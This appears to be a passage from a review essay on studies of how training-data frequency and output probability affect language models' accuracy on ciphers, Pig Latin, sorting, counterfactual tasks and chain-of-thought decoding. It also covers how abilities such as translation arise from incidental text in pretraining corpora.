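| Sorting numbers | descending | ascending | about 1.5 to 1 | 80 and 82 |

To turn an English word into Pig Latin, a speaker moves its opening consonants to the end and adds -ay, so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Variants differ on words that begin with a vowel, so "in" can become "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". In the Pile, McCoy and colleagues found 68 passages that used -way for these words, 46 that used -ay, 26 that used -yay and 8 that used -hay. They added a fifth variant, -say, which did not occur in the Pile.

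GPT-4's accuracy at translating English into Pig Latin was higher for more common variants, ranging from 23% to 42%. The variants treat most words identically and differ by at most one letter in the rest, so they are closer in difficulty than most of the other pairs. The -ay variant has the simplest rule, because it adds the same ending to every word, but GPT-4 was no better at it than at the more common -way variant.

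Some of GPT-4's mistakes suggest that a common variant can interfere with a rare one. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, the prompt specified the -yay variant of Pig Latin, but GPT-4 wrote "inay" and "ofay", which follow the more common -ay rule. It also made errors in words that every variant treats alike, so this interference can't explain all its failures.

Frequency had no significant effect when the models translated the same variants back into English. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. This makes sense because a reader can often recognise "in" inside "inhay" without knowing which variant the writer used. The counts are small, and a survey of speakers found -ay more popular than -way, so the order of the top two variants may depend on the source.

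For acronyms, the models had to join either the first or the second letters of seven words. McCoy and colleagues drew the words from the same vocabulary and used the same answers in both conditions, so neither unfamiliar words nor unfamiliar answers can explain the fall from 76% to 3%. The second-letter task may still be harder in itself, because a model may represent a word's first letter, which is useful for many other purposes such as alphabetizing, more clearly than its second. The spelling test doesn't rule this out, since spelling a word one letter at a time is easier than picking out its second letter directly.

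The two formulas require the same operations, a multiplication and an addition. With the same inputs for both, GPT-4 scored 33% on the Celsius formula and 0% on the other. The same inputs produce different answers under the two formulas, and some answers might be easier to produce than others, so a second test used inputs that led to the same answers. On that test, GPT-4 scored 44% on the Celsius formula and 0% on the other, while GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

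In another test, McCoy and colleagues changed only the description of the formula. One prompt gave only the instruction to multiply by 9/5 and add 32. Another first stated that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, then gave the same instruction. The inputs were above 500 and not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the temperature pairs the researchers had found in a sample of C4. Both models were significantly more accurate when the prompt mentioned temperature.

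The arithmetic was identical, so its difficulty cannot explain the improvement. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have a general procedure for the formula that they apply more reliably in a familiar context, or they may have memorised pairs of temperatures that they can retrieve only when the prompt mentions the scales. Without the training text, the researchers could not rule out memorised pairs. Adding a sentence with no useful information also improved accuracy, though by less, so wording had an effect of its own.

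### Sorting words and sorting numbers

McCoy and colleagues found more than 95,000 uses of "in alphabetical order" in C4 but only 629 of "in reverse alphabetical order". GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. GPT-3.5 scored 76% and 15%.

Reverse alphabetical order may be harder regardless of how often it appears in pretraining data. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to start with the word that comes last alphabetically. A person might sort the list normally and then read it backwards, but these prompts didn't let the model write an intermediate list.

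Sorting numbers provides a control for this because the two directions have similar counts in C4, where "in ascending order" occurs 21,562 times and "in descending order" 31,378 times. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, and GPT-3.5's was 66% and 58%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Reversing the order lowered GPT-4's score by 48 percentage points with words and 2 with numbers. For GPT-3.5, the losses were 61 and 8 points. The control with numbers matters more than another example of models doing better on a common task than a rare one, because it tests frequency against a general difficulty with reversal. If reversal were difficult in itself, the loss should have been large with numbers too, whereas the frequency explanation predicts that the gap will almost disappear.

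The control does not rule out a narrower difficulty. Many people recite the alphabet only forwards but count both up and down. If training text has the same imbalance, language models may be worse at going backwards through letters than through numbers. That would also be an effect of frequency, but the frequency of a component skill rather than of sorting itself.

The frequency estimate for numbers is also uncertain. People often list numbers in ascending order without saying so, as in numbered pages and lists of years. McCoy and colleagues note that counting such cases would offset the apparent lead of descending order. Ascending order could even turn out to be much more common overall. If so, the similar scores would suggest that extra examples stop helping once a model has seen enough of both variants. Either way, the result counts against the idea that models struggle with every reversed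 order.

### Default and counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked a similar question without measuring frequency in a corpus. They took tasks that language models did well and changed a rule that people normally take for granted. They call the usual version the default and the altered version counterfactual. For example, 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. A model with a general method for addition should handle both.

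Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude, and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. In one, the models worked with a version of Python that numbered list items from 1 rather than 0. Others involved guitars with altered tunings, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and drawings that had to be upside down.

A model might fail a counterfactual task because it has ignored the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a simpler question that also depended on the rule. For arithmetic in base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that answers correctly has at least responded to the change of base. McCoy and colleagues had no equivalent check. GPT-4's use of -ay in place of -yay is the kind of error such a check is meant to detect.

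All the models did consistently worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step. In some cases, including arithmetic, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its losses. But the models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the default version generally did better on the counterfactual one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

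The differences among counterfactual versions are more like the evidence from ciphers. In the arithmetic task, the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how common the bases are, since programmers use 8 and 16. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, and base 16 needs six extra digits where base 11 needs one, so neither closeness to base 10 nor simplicity predicts this result. GPT-4 also did better with a popular alternative guitar tuning than with less common ones.

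For the remaining guitar and ukulele tunings, however, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. One possible reason is that a model starts from the standard fingering and adjusts it, so more distant tunings require more adjustment. Frequency alone would predict this steady decline only if people also use the more distant tunings less.

Wu and colleagues included up to 16 solved additions in GPT-4's prompt for each base. This narrowed the accuracy gap between base 10 and the other bases, but the gap remained substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16, and each extra example was helping less by the end. If the only difficulty had been identifying the task, a few examples should have closed most of the gap.

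The researchers also gave GPT-4 three- and four-digit additions. As the numbers got longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. That interpretation is doubtful for the longer sums, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for a model to have seen most of the sums. A procedure that makes fewer errors per digit in base 10 would produce the same pattern, and so would memorised results for single columns.

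McCoy and colleagues regard the default versions as a special case of common tasks. Some of their own pairs, such as the Pig Latin variants, have no natural default, and they counted how often several of the variants appear in a corpus. Wu and colleagues say they can't know how rare their counterfactual conditions are in the training text. If some are fairly common, the gap for truly unfamiliar tasks could be larger than the one they measured. The two studies used different tasks and have complementary weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

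### Whether matched variants are equally difficult

McCoy and colleagues compare variants that are formally equally complex, meaning that one simple algorithm could solve both with a small change. The variants may still differ in difficulty for a particular model. Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, while sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer than in base 10, so either could count as harder.

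A task's difficulty also depends on the method used to solve it. Wu and colleagues asked models to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. If a model stores the melody as a pattern of intervals, every key should be about equally easy. If it stores the notes in the original key, it has to recall a note and then transpose it, so the unusual key is harder only because of how the model learned the melody. In such cases, frequency and difficulty are compatible explanations, because the frequency of one version has made the other more difficult.

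Testing people on the same items would give an independent measure of difficulty, but McCoy and colleagues did not do this. They expect that people would also do better on familiar variants, but by a smaller margin than the models did. Wu and colleagues expect people to do worse on unfamiliar versions under time pressure, but not necessarily when they have time to work carefully.

Some pairs are stronger evidence than others. Rot-2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 decoded well, so a difficulty that steadily rises or falls with shift size can't explain its low score. The Pig Latin variants differ by only one letter, and the number-sorting control addresses reversal directly. Second-letter acronyms are weaker evidence because a word's second letter may be harder to find regardless of how often people form such acronyms.

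A frequency effect can also go undetected if both variants are too easy. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored about equally on common and rare variants in the original tests. When they made every word in the sorting lists begin with "i", so that the first letter no longer helped, the model was again substantially more accurate at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

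## Likely answers and step-by-step decoding

GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 also depends on the hidden message. The model did much better when the message was an ordinary English sentence than when it was a scrambled string of English words. Task frequency can't explain this difference, because the task was the same and rot-13 treats the letters of both messages the same way. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question.

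### Output probability and frequency

Term frequency and task frequency are both counts of something in a corpus, whereas output probability measures how likely a sequence of words is. A sentence that nobody has written before can still be likely if its words fit together. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is far more likely than the same words in random order, even if neither version occurs in the training text. McCoy and colleagues estimated these probabilities with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

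Pretraining frequency and output probability overlap when the answer is a single word or number, since a common number is also likely text. Output probability could therefore explain some of the accuracy gap that Razeghi and colleagues found when they counted how often operands appeared near answers.

### Bayes' rule and imperfect decoding

McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect from the problem that training poses. Given an input, a next-word predictor should produce the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule,

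P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, P(input | output) is the probability of the coded message if a given sentence were the original, so it measures how well that sentence fits the code. P(output) is the probability of the sentence by itself.

Only one sentence produces a given message in rot-13. A perfect decoder would give that sentence a fit of 1 and every other sentence a fit of 0, so P(output) would make no difference. A trained network only approximates the fit and rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so several sentences remain possible and P(output) helps decide between them.

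Suppose the correct sentence is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and the only rival is the same sentence with "come" in place of "code". Suppose also that the rival is 20 times likelier as text. If the model's estimates of the fit are 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.1 for the rival, the correct sentence gets a probability of

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.9 / 2.9, or about 31%.

The model would probably give the wrong answer, although it has decoded the message fairly well. With estimates of 0.999 and 0.001, the same calculation gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 / 1.019, or about 98%. A model that always gives its most probable answer would switch to the correct answer once its estimate of the fit passed 20/21, or about 0.95.

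By this argument, output probability should matter most for tasks that a model has learned poorly. If rare tasks are the poorly learned ones, unlikely answers should reduce accuracy most on those tasks.

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate these two terms. Any mechanism that favours fluent text when the evidence is uncertain would behave similarly.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

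To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues prepared three sets of sentences. The likely set was the 100 Global Voices sentences from the comparison of 25 shifts. For the intermediate set, they replaced some words with words of the same length that were grammatical but improbable in context, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the unlikely set, they shuffled the words of the intermediate sentences, leaving the first and last in place. The encoded versions of the three sets were about equally improbable.

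The table compares GPT-4's accuracy at the two extremes on rot-13 and four other tasks. For acronyms, the answers were common and rare words.

| Task | Likely answers (%) | Unlikely answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Forming acronyms from first letters | 76 | 67 |

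The article-swapping result is harder to interpret than the others because the input and the answer share most of their word order, so their probabilities tend to be correlated.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models' mistakes would favour likely sentences. They changed one word in each likely sentence to a similarly spelled word that made little sense, encoded the result in rot-13, and asked the models to decode it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the sensible word more often than they gave the altered one, which was correct. In one case GPT-4 turned "otters" back into "others", a change of one letter. Random errors would seldom restore the sensible word. The unaltered sentences came from the web, however, so GPT-4 may have memorised some of them in training rather than produced them because they were plausible.

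When GPT-4 had hardly learned a cipher, its answers had almost nothing to do with the message. Its answers were on average 3.4 single-letter edits away from the correct sentence in rot-13, but 68.4 in rot-10. Several of the rot-10 answers were famous quotations, including the opening of "To be or not to be". The Bayesian account predicts this, since a model that gets almost no information from the code must rely almost entirely on P(output).

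That account does not explain every error. In rot-2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word. McCoy and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the prompt, which mentioned ciphers and decoding and so made related words more likely in the answer.

They also found an effect of output probability in counting, where they could control for the size of the number. They picked numbers that occur at least twice as often in C4 as their close neighbours, then compared the models' accuracy on lists of those lengths with accuracy on lists one or two items longer or shorter. The average size was the same in both groups, but the models counted much more accurately when the correct count was the common number. For example, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29 letters. Many common numbers are round, and a model that only estimates the length may answer with a round number because its P(output)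 is higher.

### Likely and unlikely inputs

Input probability had weaker and less consistent effects. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode English into rot-13, it scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones. Input probability had no significant effect when GPT-4 reversed sentences, wrote Pig Latin or formed acronyms, and its effects on counting were small and inconsistent.

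The researchers had expected this difference. An unlikely input lowers accuracy only if the task requires the model to have learned something about that particular input. For example, GPT-4 gave the correct date of birth for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures but 23% of the least mentioned. Output probability can affect the answer whenever the model is uncertain, which happens much more often.

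Rot-13 allows a direct comparison of encoding and decoding because they are the same function. Moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back. On likely sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% at decoding, where the answer is English, and 21% at encoding, where the answer is a string such as "Jryy". GPT-3.5 scored 21% at decoding and 2% at encoding. McCoy and colleagues conclude that an improbable answer lowers accuracy more than an improbable question does.

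Answer length may explain part of this gap. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer splits text in a shift cipher into about 2.5 times as many tokens as the English original. A model that encodes a sentence therefore has to produce more tokens, each of which could be wrong.

### Writing out the steps

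In these tests, the models had to give the decoded sentence immediately. A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. For a cipher, it decodes one letter per line and then joins the letters. The plausibility of the whole sentence should matter less when the model is decoding a single letter, so one might expect a chain of thought to remove the effect of output probability.

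Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with single words. They chose shift ciphers because these let them vary separately how far the letters move, how common the cipher is, and how likely the answer is.

Every word had seven letters and consisted of two GPT-4 tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so differences in tokenization could not affect the comparison. The researchers scored each word by the probability GPT-2 gave it after the phrase "The word is", and sorted the words into five bins. The most probable bin contained words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw". They tested 100 words from each bin in all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 problems per prompt.

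They used four kinds of prompt, each with one solved example:

- The standard prompt described the cipher and gave an encoded word with its solution, but no steps.
- The text prompt showed the model how to decode one letter at a time.
- The maths prompt converted each letter to its position in the alphabet, subtracted the shift, and converted the result back. It also supplied the table of positions.
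- The number prompt used the same subtraction on a list of numbers, with no letters in the question or the answer.

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. The text prompt raised its average to 32%, and the maths prompt raised it further. With the number prompt, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on every shift, and most of its few errors were unfinished answers.

The number task has the same structure as the rot-4 cipher. Both require subtracting 4 from each item and wrapping round at the end of the sequence. GPT-4 could evidently do that subtraction repeatedly and collect the results, so an inability to do the arithmetic can't explain its errors with letters. Prabhakar and colleagues infer that its chain of thought was not a purely symbolic procedure, since such a procedure would have scored 100% on letters too.

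The text and number prompts differ in two ways, because the number prompt replaces letters with numbers and also includes an instruction to write out the subtraction. The maths prompt is a better comparison with the number prompt because it spells out the same subtraction. It also provides the table of letters, yet GPT-4 still made errors that it did not make with numbers. These errors must arise when GPT-4 converts between letters and positions or assembles the final word.

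### Distance, likely words and the peak at 13

Prabhakar and colleagues predicted how accuracy would vary with the way a model solved the task. A symbolic procedure would always be correct. A noisy procedure, which sometimes gets an operation wrong, would be less accurate as the number of operations rose. Memorisation would be more accurate on common shifts, and reliance on probability would be more accurate on likely words. A model could combine several of these methods, and GPT-4's results showed signs of the noisy procedure, memorisation and reliance on probability.

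Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This suggests that GPT-4 could move in either direction, since undoing a shift of 25 takes 25 steps backwards but only one step forwards. A shift of n would then require min(n, 26 − n) steps per letter. If each step were right 99% of the time, GPT-4 would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time at a shift of 1 but only 43% at a shift of 12.

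GPT-4's errors support the idea that it used both directions. For shifts of 20 to 23, many of the wrong letters it wrote fitted a shift of 26 − n instead of n. When asked to undo a shift of 22, for instance, it sometimes moved a letter back 4 places instead of forward 4. These results do not establish that GPT-4 counts through the alphabet inside each written step. It may have learned which letters are close together better than which are far apart, perhaps because neighbouring letters are listed together more often in text.

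Likely words were much easier to decode. In rot-13, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% in the least likely bin to 70% in the likeliest.

Accuracy also peaked at a shift of 13. This is the largest distance when letters can be counted in either direction, so a noisy procedure should do worst there, but it is also the most common shift in C4. Rot-1 and rot-3 are less informative because they are both common and short, so either property could explain high accuracy. The peak appeared with both the maths and text prompts, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed the same general trends as GPT-4.

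To check these impressions, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. With n as the shift, it has the form

log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ log P(input) + b₂ log P(output) + b₃ (frequency of the shift in C4) + b₄ n + b₅ min(n, 26 − n).

Output probability, shift frequency, n and min(n, 26 − n) all had significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). Input probability was not a significant factor, but every input was a string of encoded letters, so nearly all were very improbable.

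The evidence for an effect of output probability is stronger than the evidence for an effect of shift frequency, although the p-values are similar. Output probability varied from word to word, while shift frequency has only 25 values, and the count for rot-13 is far larger than the rest. The apparent effect of frequency therefore depends heavily on that one shift.

### Answers that depart from the steps

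The written steps suggest where output probability affects decoding. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. If the letters are S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model that favours likely words might write "STAY". That would be a mistake if the original was "STAZ", but it would correct an error in the steps if the original was "STAY".

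The table shows the results for two shifts, with 100 words in each row.

| Shift | Words | Steps correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) | Wrong steps but correct answer (%) | Correct steps but wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4 | Unlikely | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13 | Likely | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13 | Unlikely | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

In rot-13, GPT-4 got the steps right for 16% of the words, whether the words were likely or not. The entire gap in final accuracy, from 26% for unlikely words to 70% for likely ones, arose when it wrote the final word after the steps. Rot-4 shows nearly the same pattern, with similar accuracy in the steps and a 45-point gap in the answers. Decoding one letter at a time largely kept output probability from affecting the steps, but it still affected the final word.

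The peak in accuracy at rot-13 also comes from the final answer. GPT-4's steps were less accurate for rot-13 than for rot-4, as expected from a noisy procedure, but it gave the correct final answer after wrong steps much more often. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 by going directly from the coded word to a remembered solution, and could weigh that solution against the letters it had written.

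Another possible explanation of the peak at rot-13 is that moving a letter 13 places in the wrong direction still gives the right result, so the direction mistakes GPT-4 made at other shifts do no harm there. This could make the steps more accurate, but it can't explain why the answers were 70% accurate when the steps were 16% accurate.

Likely words at these two shifts seem to be favourable cases. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, across shifts generally, GPT-4's answers were less accurate than its steps, especially for unlikely words.

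GPT-4's accuracy depended on writing out the steps, even though it often departed from them. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. The example in the prompt mattered much less, since GPT-4 performed about as well when the example contained random letters, or used rot-14 while the instructions described rot-13. GPT-4 apparently took the layout of the steps from the example and the rule from elsewhere.

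### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 produced a chain of thought because it was prompted to. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem, to train o1-preview to produce one. OpenAI hides o1-preview's chain of thought from users but reports how many tokens it contains, which gives a measure of difficulty besides accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most likely sentences in the shift cipher test and 47% of the least likely. It was more accurate than GPT-4 on both groups, but measured in odds, its accuracy depended no less on how likely the sentence was. Going from unlikely to likely sentences multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 7 for GPT-4 and about 13 for o1-preview. In all four tasks in which the researchers varied output probability, o1-preview also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

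Task frequency also affected o1-preview, although easier tests had not shown this. The model decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the sentences were likely, but it did better on rot-13 when their probability was intermediate or low. The Bayesian argument predicts this pattern, because only a likely answer can make up for a poor grasp of the cipher.

Token counts could differ even when accuracy was nearly perfect. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second-letter version. For sorting, Pig Latin and the linear functions, however, it used about the same number of tokens for the common and rare variants.

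McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the remaining effect. The model may be biased towards likely text in everything it generates, including the hidden steps, or it may be more likely to produce reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. They could not test either idea because they had no access to the hidden steps.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies tested more recent models on several ciphers. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) encoded 262 passages in nine ciphers and gave 18 models three solved examples of each cipher without naming the cipher. Maskey and colleagues encoded 501 texts in nine ways and gave seven models either no examples or one example of each method. Both studies counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original exactly.

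Both studies included a shift cipher and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y. The table gives accuracy when the models were given solved examples. The studies used different releases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Rot-13, Li and colleagues (%) | Atbash, Li and colleagues (%) | Rot-3, Maskey and colleagues (%) | Atbash, Maskey and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
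| GPT-4o | 38 | 3 | 90 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 75 | 99 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 59 | not tested | not tested |
| o1 | 60 | 79 | not tested | not tested |
| o4-mini | not tested | not tested | 90 | 88 |

GPT-4o did far worse on Atbash than on the shift ciphers, while the reasoning models o1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had much smaller gaps or did better on Atbash. Maskey and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models generalise better to less familiar ciphers. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, also had small gaps. Neither study counted how often the ciphers occur in a corpus. Atbash also has only one possible key, which makes it easier to identify from examples than a shift cipher, which has 25 possible keys.

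Identifying the cipher was a large part of the difficulty for some models. When Li and colleagues named the algorithm, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points, o1-mini's by 14.5, and Claude 3.5's by 5.3. A reasoning model that scored low in the main test may therefore still be able to decode a cipher once it knows the rule.

A test by Li and colleagues provides the clearest later evidence about output probability. They added noise to the 40 passages that were most predictable for another language model. Claude 3.5's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, from 24% to 6%. The models also tended to replace words with synonyms, which letter-by-letter decoding would hardly ever do. This suggests that they decoded part of a passage and predicted the rest from its meaning.

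Maskey and colleagues found smaller drops in accuracy on Shakespearean text. Compared with ordinary text, accuracy was 9 points lower for Claude 3.5, 16 points lower for GPT-4o and 13 points lower for GPT-4o mini. Shakespeare's lines differ from modern prose in vocabulary and word order, so they test the effect of output probability less precisely than a sentence with a single altered word. Some of the lines are also famous, which would raise their probability.

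*Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn languages from a prompt, reports that a model that couldn't decipher encoded Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. English is the most likely guess for a model with no better evidence, though the model often guessed correctly when the language was Polish.

These results show that the effect persisted in reasoning models up to early 2025, though it was weaker for common ciphers and likely sentences. They don't measure its size in the much stronger models of late 2026. The Bayesian argument implies that the effect should disappear from tasks a model has mastered and remain in tasks where the model is still uncertain. A test of a current model would therefore need ciphers rarer than rot-13, or messages that are longer or less predictable than ordinary sentences.

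Such a test would also have to stop the model from running code, because a script that moves each letter back 13 places returns "otters" as reliably as "others". McCoy and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model could avoid favouring likely answers by passing the work to a program that makes no probabilistic judgements. Models in *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) already do this, writing scripts to attack real encryption schemes.

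## In what sense an ability is incidental

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody set out to teach GPT-4 rot-13, but it had probably processed many examples of the cipher in web text. Whether developers aimed at an ability and whether the corpus contained examples of it are separate questions, and the word "incidental" can refer to either. It has at least four senses:

- Nobody set the ability as a training target.
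- The corpus contains no examples of the task.
- The corpus contains examples of the task, but nobody put them there on purpose.
- The corpus contains the procedure, either as instructions or as examples with other inputs, but not the particular problem in the test.

An ability can be incidental in several of these senses. For example, GPT-4 probably learned Celsius conversion from ordinary web pages that gave the formula and many common temperatures, but few of those pages would have contained the unusual temperatures McCoy and colleagues tested.

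### What counts as a training target

Pretraining has one target, predicting the next token, so almost everything a model can do afterwards is incidental in the sense that nobody set it as a target. That includes writing grammatical sentences, so this sense can't separate surprising abilities from expected ones. It also implies nothing about the data, since arithmetic would still be incidental in this sense if a developer added a million sums to the corpus.

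Later training phases can have more specific targets. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) finished training OLMo 2 with reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics problems. They rewarded the model only for correct answers, so mathematics was an explicit training target.

The other three senses are claims about text, and anyone with access to the corpus can check them. Presence is easier to establish than absence. One translated sentence is enough to show that a corpus contains translation, but a search that finds none may have missed examples it wasn't designed to detect.

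### Translations in PaLM's training text

Conventional translation systems learn from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it such a collection. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023) suspected that PaLM had learned from translations scattered through its training text, so they searched the 780-billion-token corpus for them.

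They first used a program that labels the language of each token to find passages that combined English with one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of all passages. A second program then represented the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, matched sentences across the two languages, and kept the pairs whose numbers were close enough. This produced over 30 million translated pairs. Only 0.34% of passages contained any of these pairs, but there were at least thousands for each of the 44 languages.

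Passages that contain two languages often don't contain translations. Briakou and colleagues read 100 of the English–French passages and found translations in about 20. Another 20 or so had related content in the two languages, such as a summary, and most of the rest contained foreign names, conversations that switched between languages, or unrelated text from the same web page.

To check the quality of the pairs, the researchers trained a separate translation system on 3.3 million French–English pairs from PaLM's corpus. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection scored 38.1, so the accidental pairs were nearly as useful for training.

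This still doesn't show that PaLM learned from them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on samples of the corpus with different kinds of text removed. They replaced the removed text with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no solved examples in the prompt.

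| Training text | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Also without other non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text with translation pairs made up only 0.5% of the full sample, but removing it cut the 1B model's score by more than half and the 8B model's by less than a tenth. With five solved examples in the prompt, the losses were 5.9 points for the 1B model and 3.0 for the 8B model. The larger model could apparently learn to translate from weaker evidence, such as separate texts in each language. Briakou and colleagues caution that the 8B model was probably under-trained, and nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size, so these results don't show how much PaLM relied on the pairs.

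The score of 17.3 with only text tagged as English may still have depended on some examples of translation, because the language tagger makes mistakes and some foreign text remained. The model also succeeded only with languages written in the Latin alphabet, which makes it easier to exploit similarities with English.

Briakou and colleagues also found that the amount of text in a language strongly predicted the number of passages with translations from it (r = 0.938). So if a model translates common languages better, we can't tell from the correlation whether the additional text or the additional translations helped. Removing only the translations from the training data can separate the two effects.

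The form of the accidental examples also mattered. Many of the pairs had labels such as "French:" or "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues labelled their prompts with each language's native name, the full PaLM's average score for translating out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure based on matching characters. Most of the gain came from answering in the right language, which PaLM did 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five solved examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. A low score without examples can therefore mean that the prompt failed to elicit an ability the model had.

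### Foreign text in "English" corpora

Several studies had reported that models trained on English transferred surprisingly well to languages they had supposedly never seen. That transfer would be an ability learned without examples. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) checked whether the training text was all English.

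Researchers ran a language classifier on each line of five English corpora, including Wikipedia and OpenWebText, and on a 14% sample of C4. All six contained foreign text, an estimated 300,000 to 406 million tokens each. C4 contained some even though its compilers had used a classifier to exclude it. They then read 200 flagged lines from each corpus. Most were at least partly in another language, but about a quarter of those from Stories, a collection of narrative text, were English that the classifier had mislabelled.

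Blevins and Zettlemoyer next tested three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, on more than 50 languages, with tasks including predicting missing text and labelling parts of speech. These models learn by filling gaps in text instead of continuing it. RoBERTa did better on languages that were more common in its training text, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.69 in magnitude. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor of performance.

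For T5, the correlation on parts of speech was only 0.13. T5's corpus contained more foreign text overall than RoBERTa's, but that text made up a smaller share of the corpus (0.22% against 0.78%). T5's tokenizer also replaced many characters from other scripts with a placeholder for unknown text. A sentence of placeholders adds to a corpus count but gives the model almost nothing to learn from, so a count of examples should include only text the model can process.

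Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the models without the foreign text, so their study doesn't establish that this text caused the transfer. They considered it nearly impossible to produce a purely English corpus at that scale. A year later, Briakou and colleagues came close to running this experiment with an English-only condition that removed most of the foreign text. The 8B model's score fell from 24.0 to 17.3 on the four most common languages, and from 13.0 to 4.7 on eleven less common ones, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This supports a causal role for the foreign text, though for a different kind of model and task.

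### Parallel phrases and few-shot prompting

For some abilities, it isn't obvious what an example in the corpus would look like. In-context learning, for instance, is the ability to pick up a task from a few-shot prompt, but ordinary text rarely looks like such a prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn this ability from pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. In one of their examples, an article refers to mortality rates "in 2015" and a few lines later to infant mortality "in 2013". A model can use the earlier phrase to predict that a year comes next in the later one.

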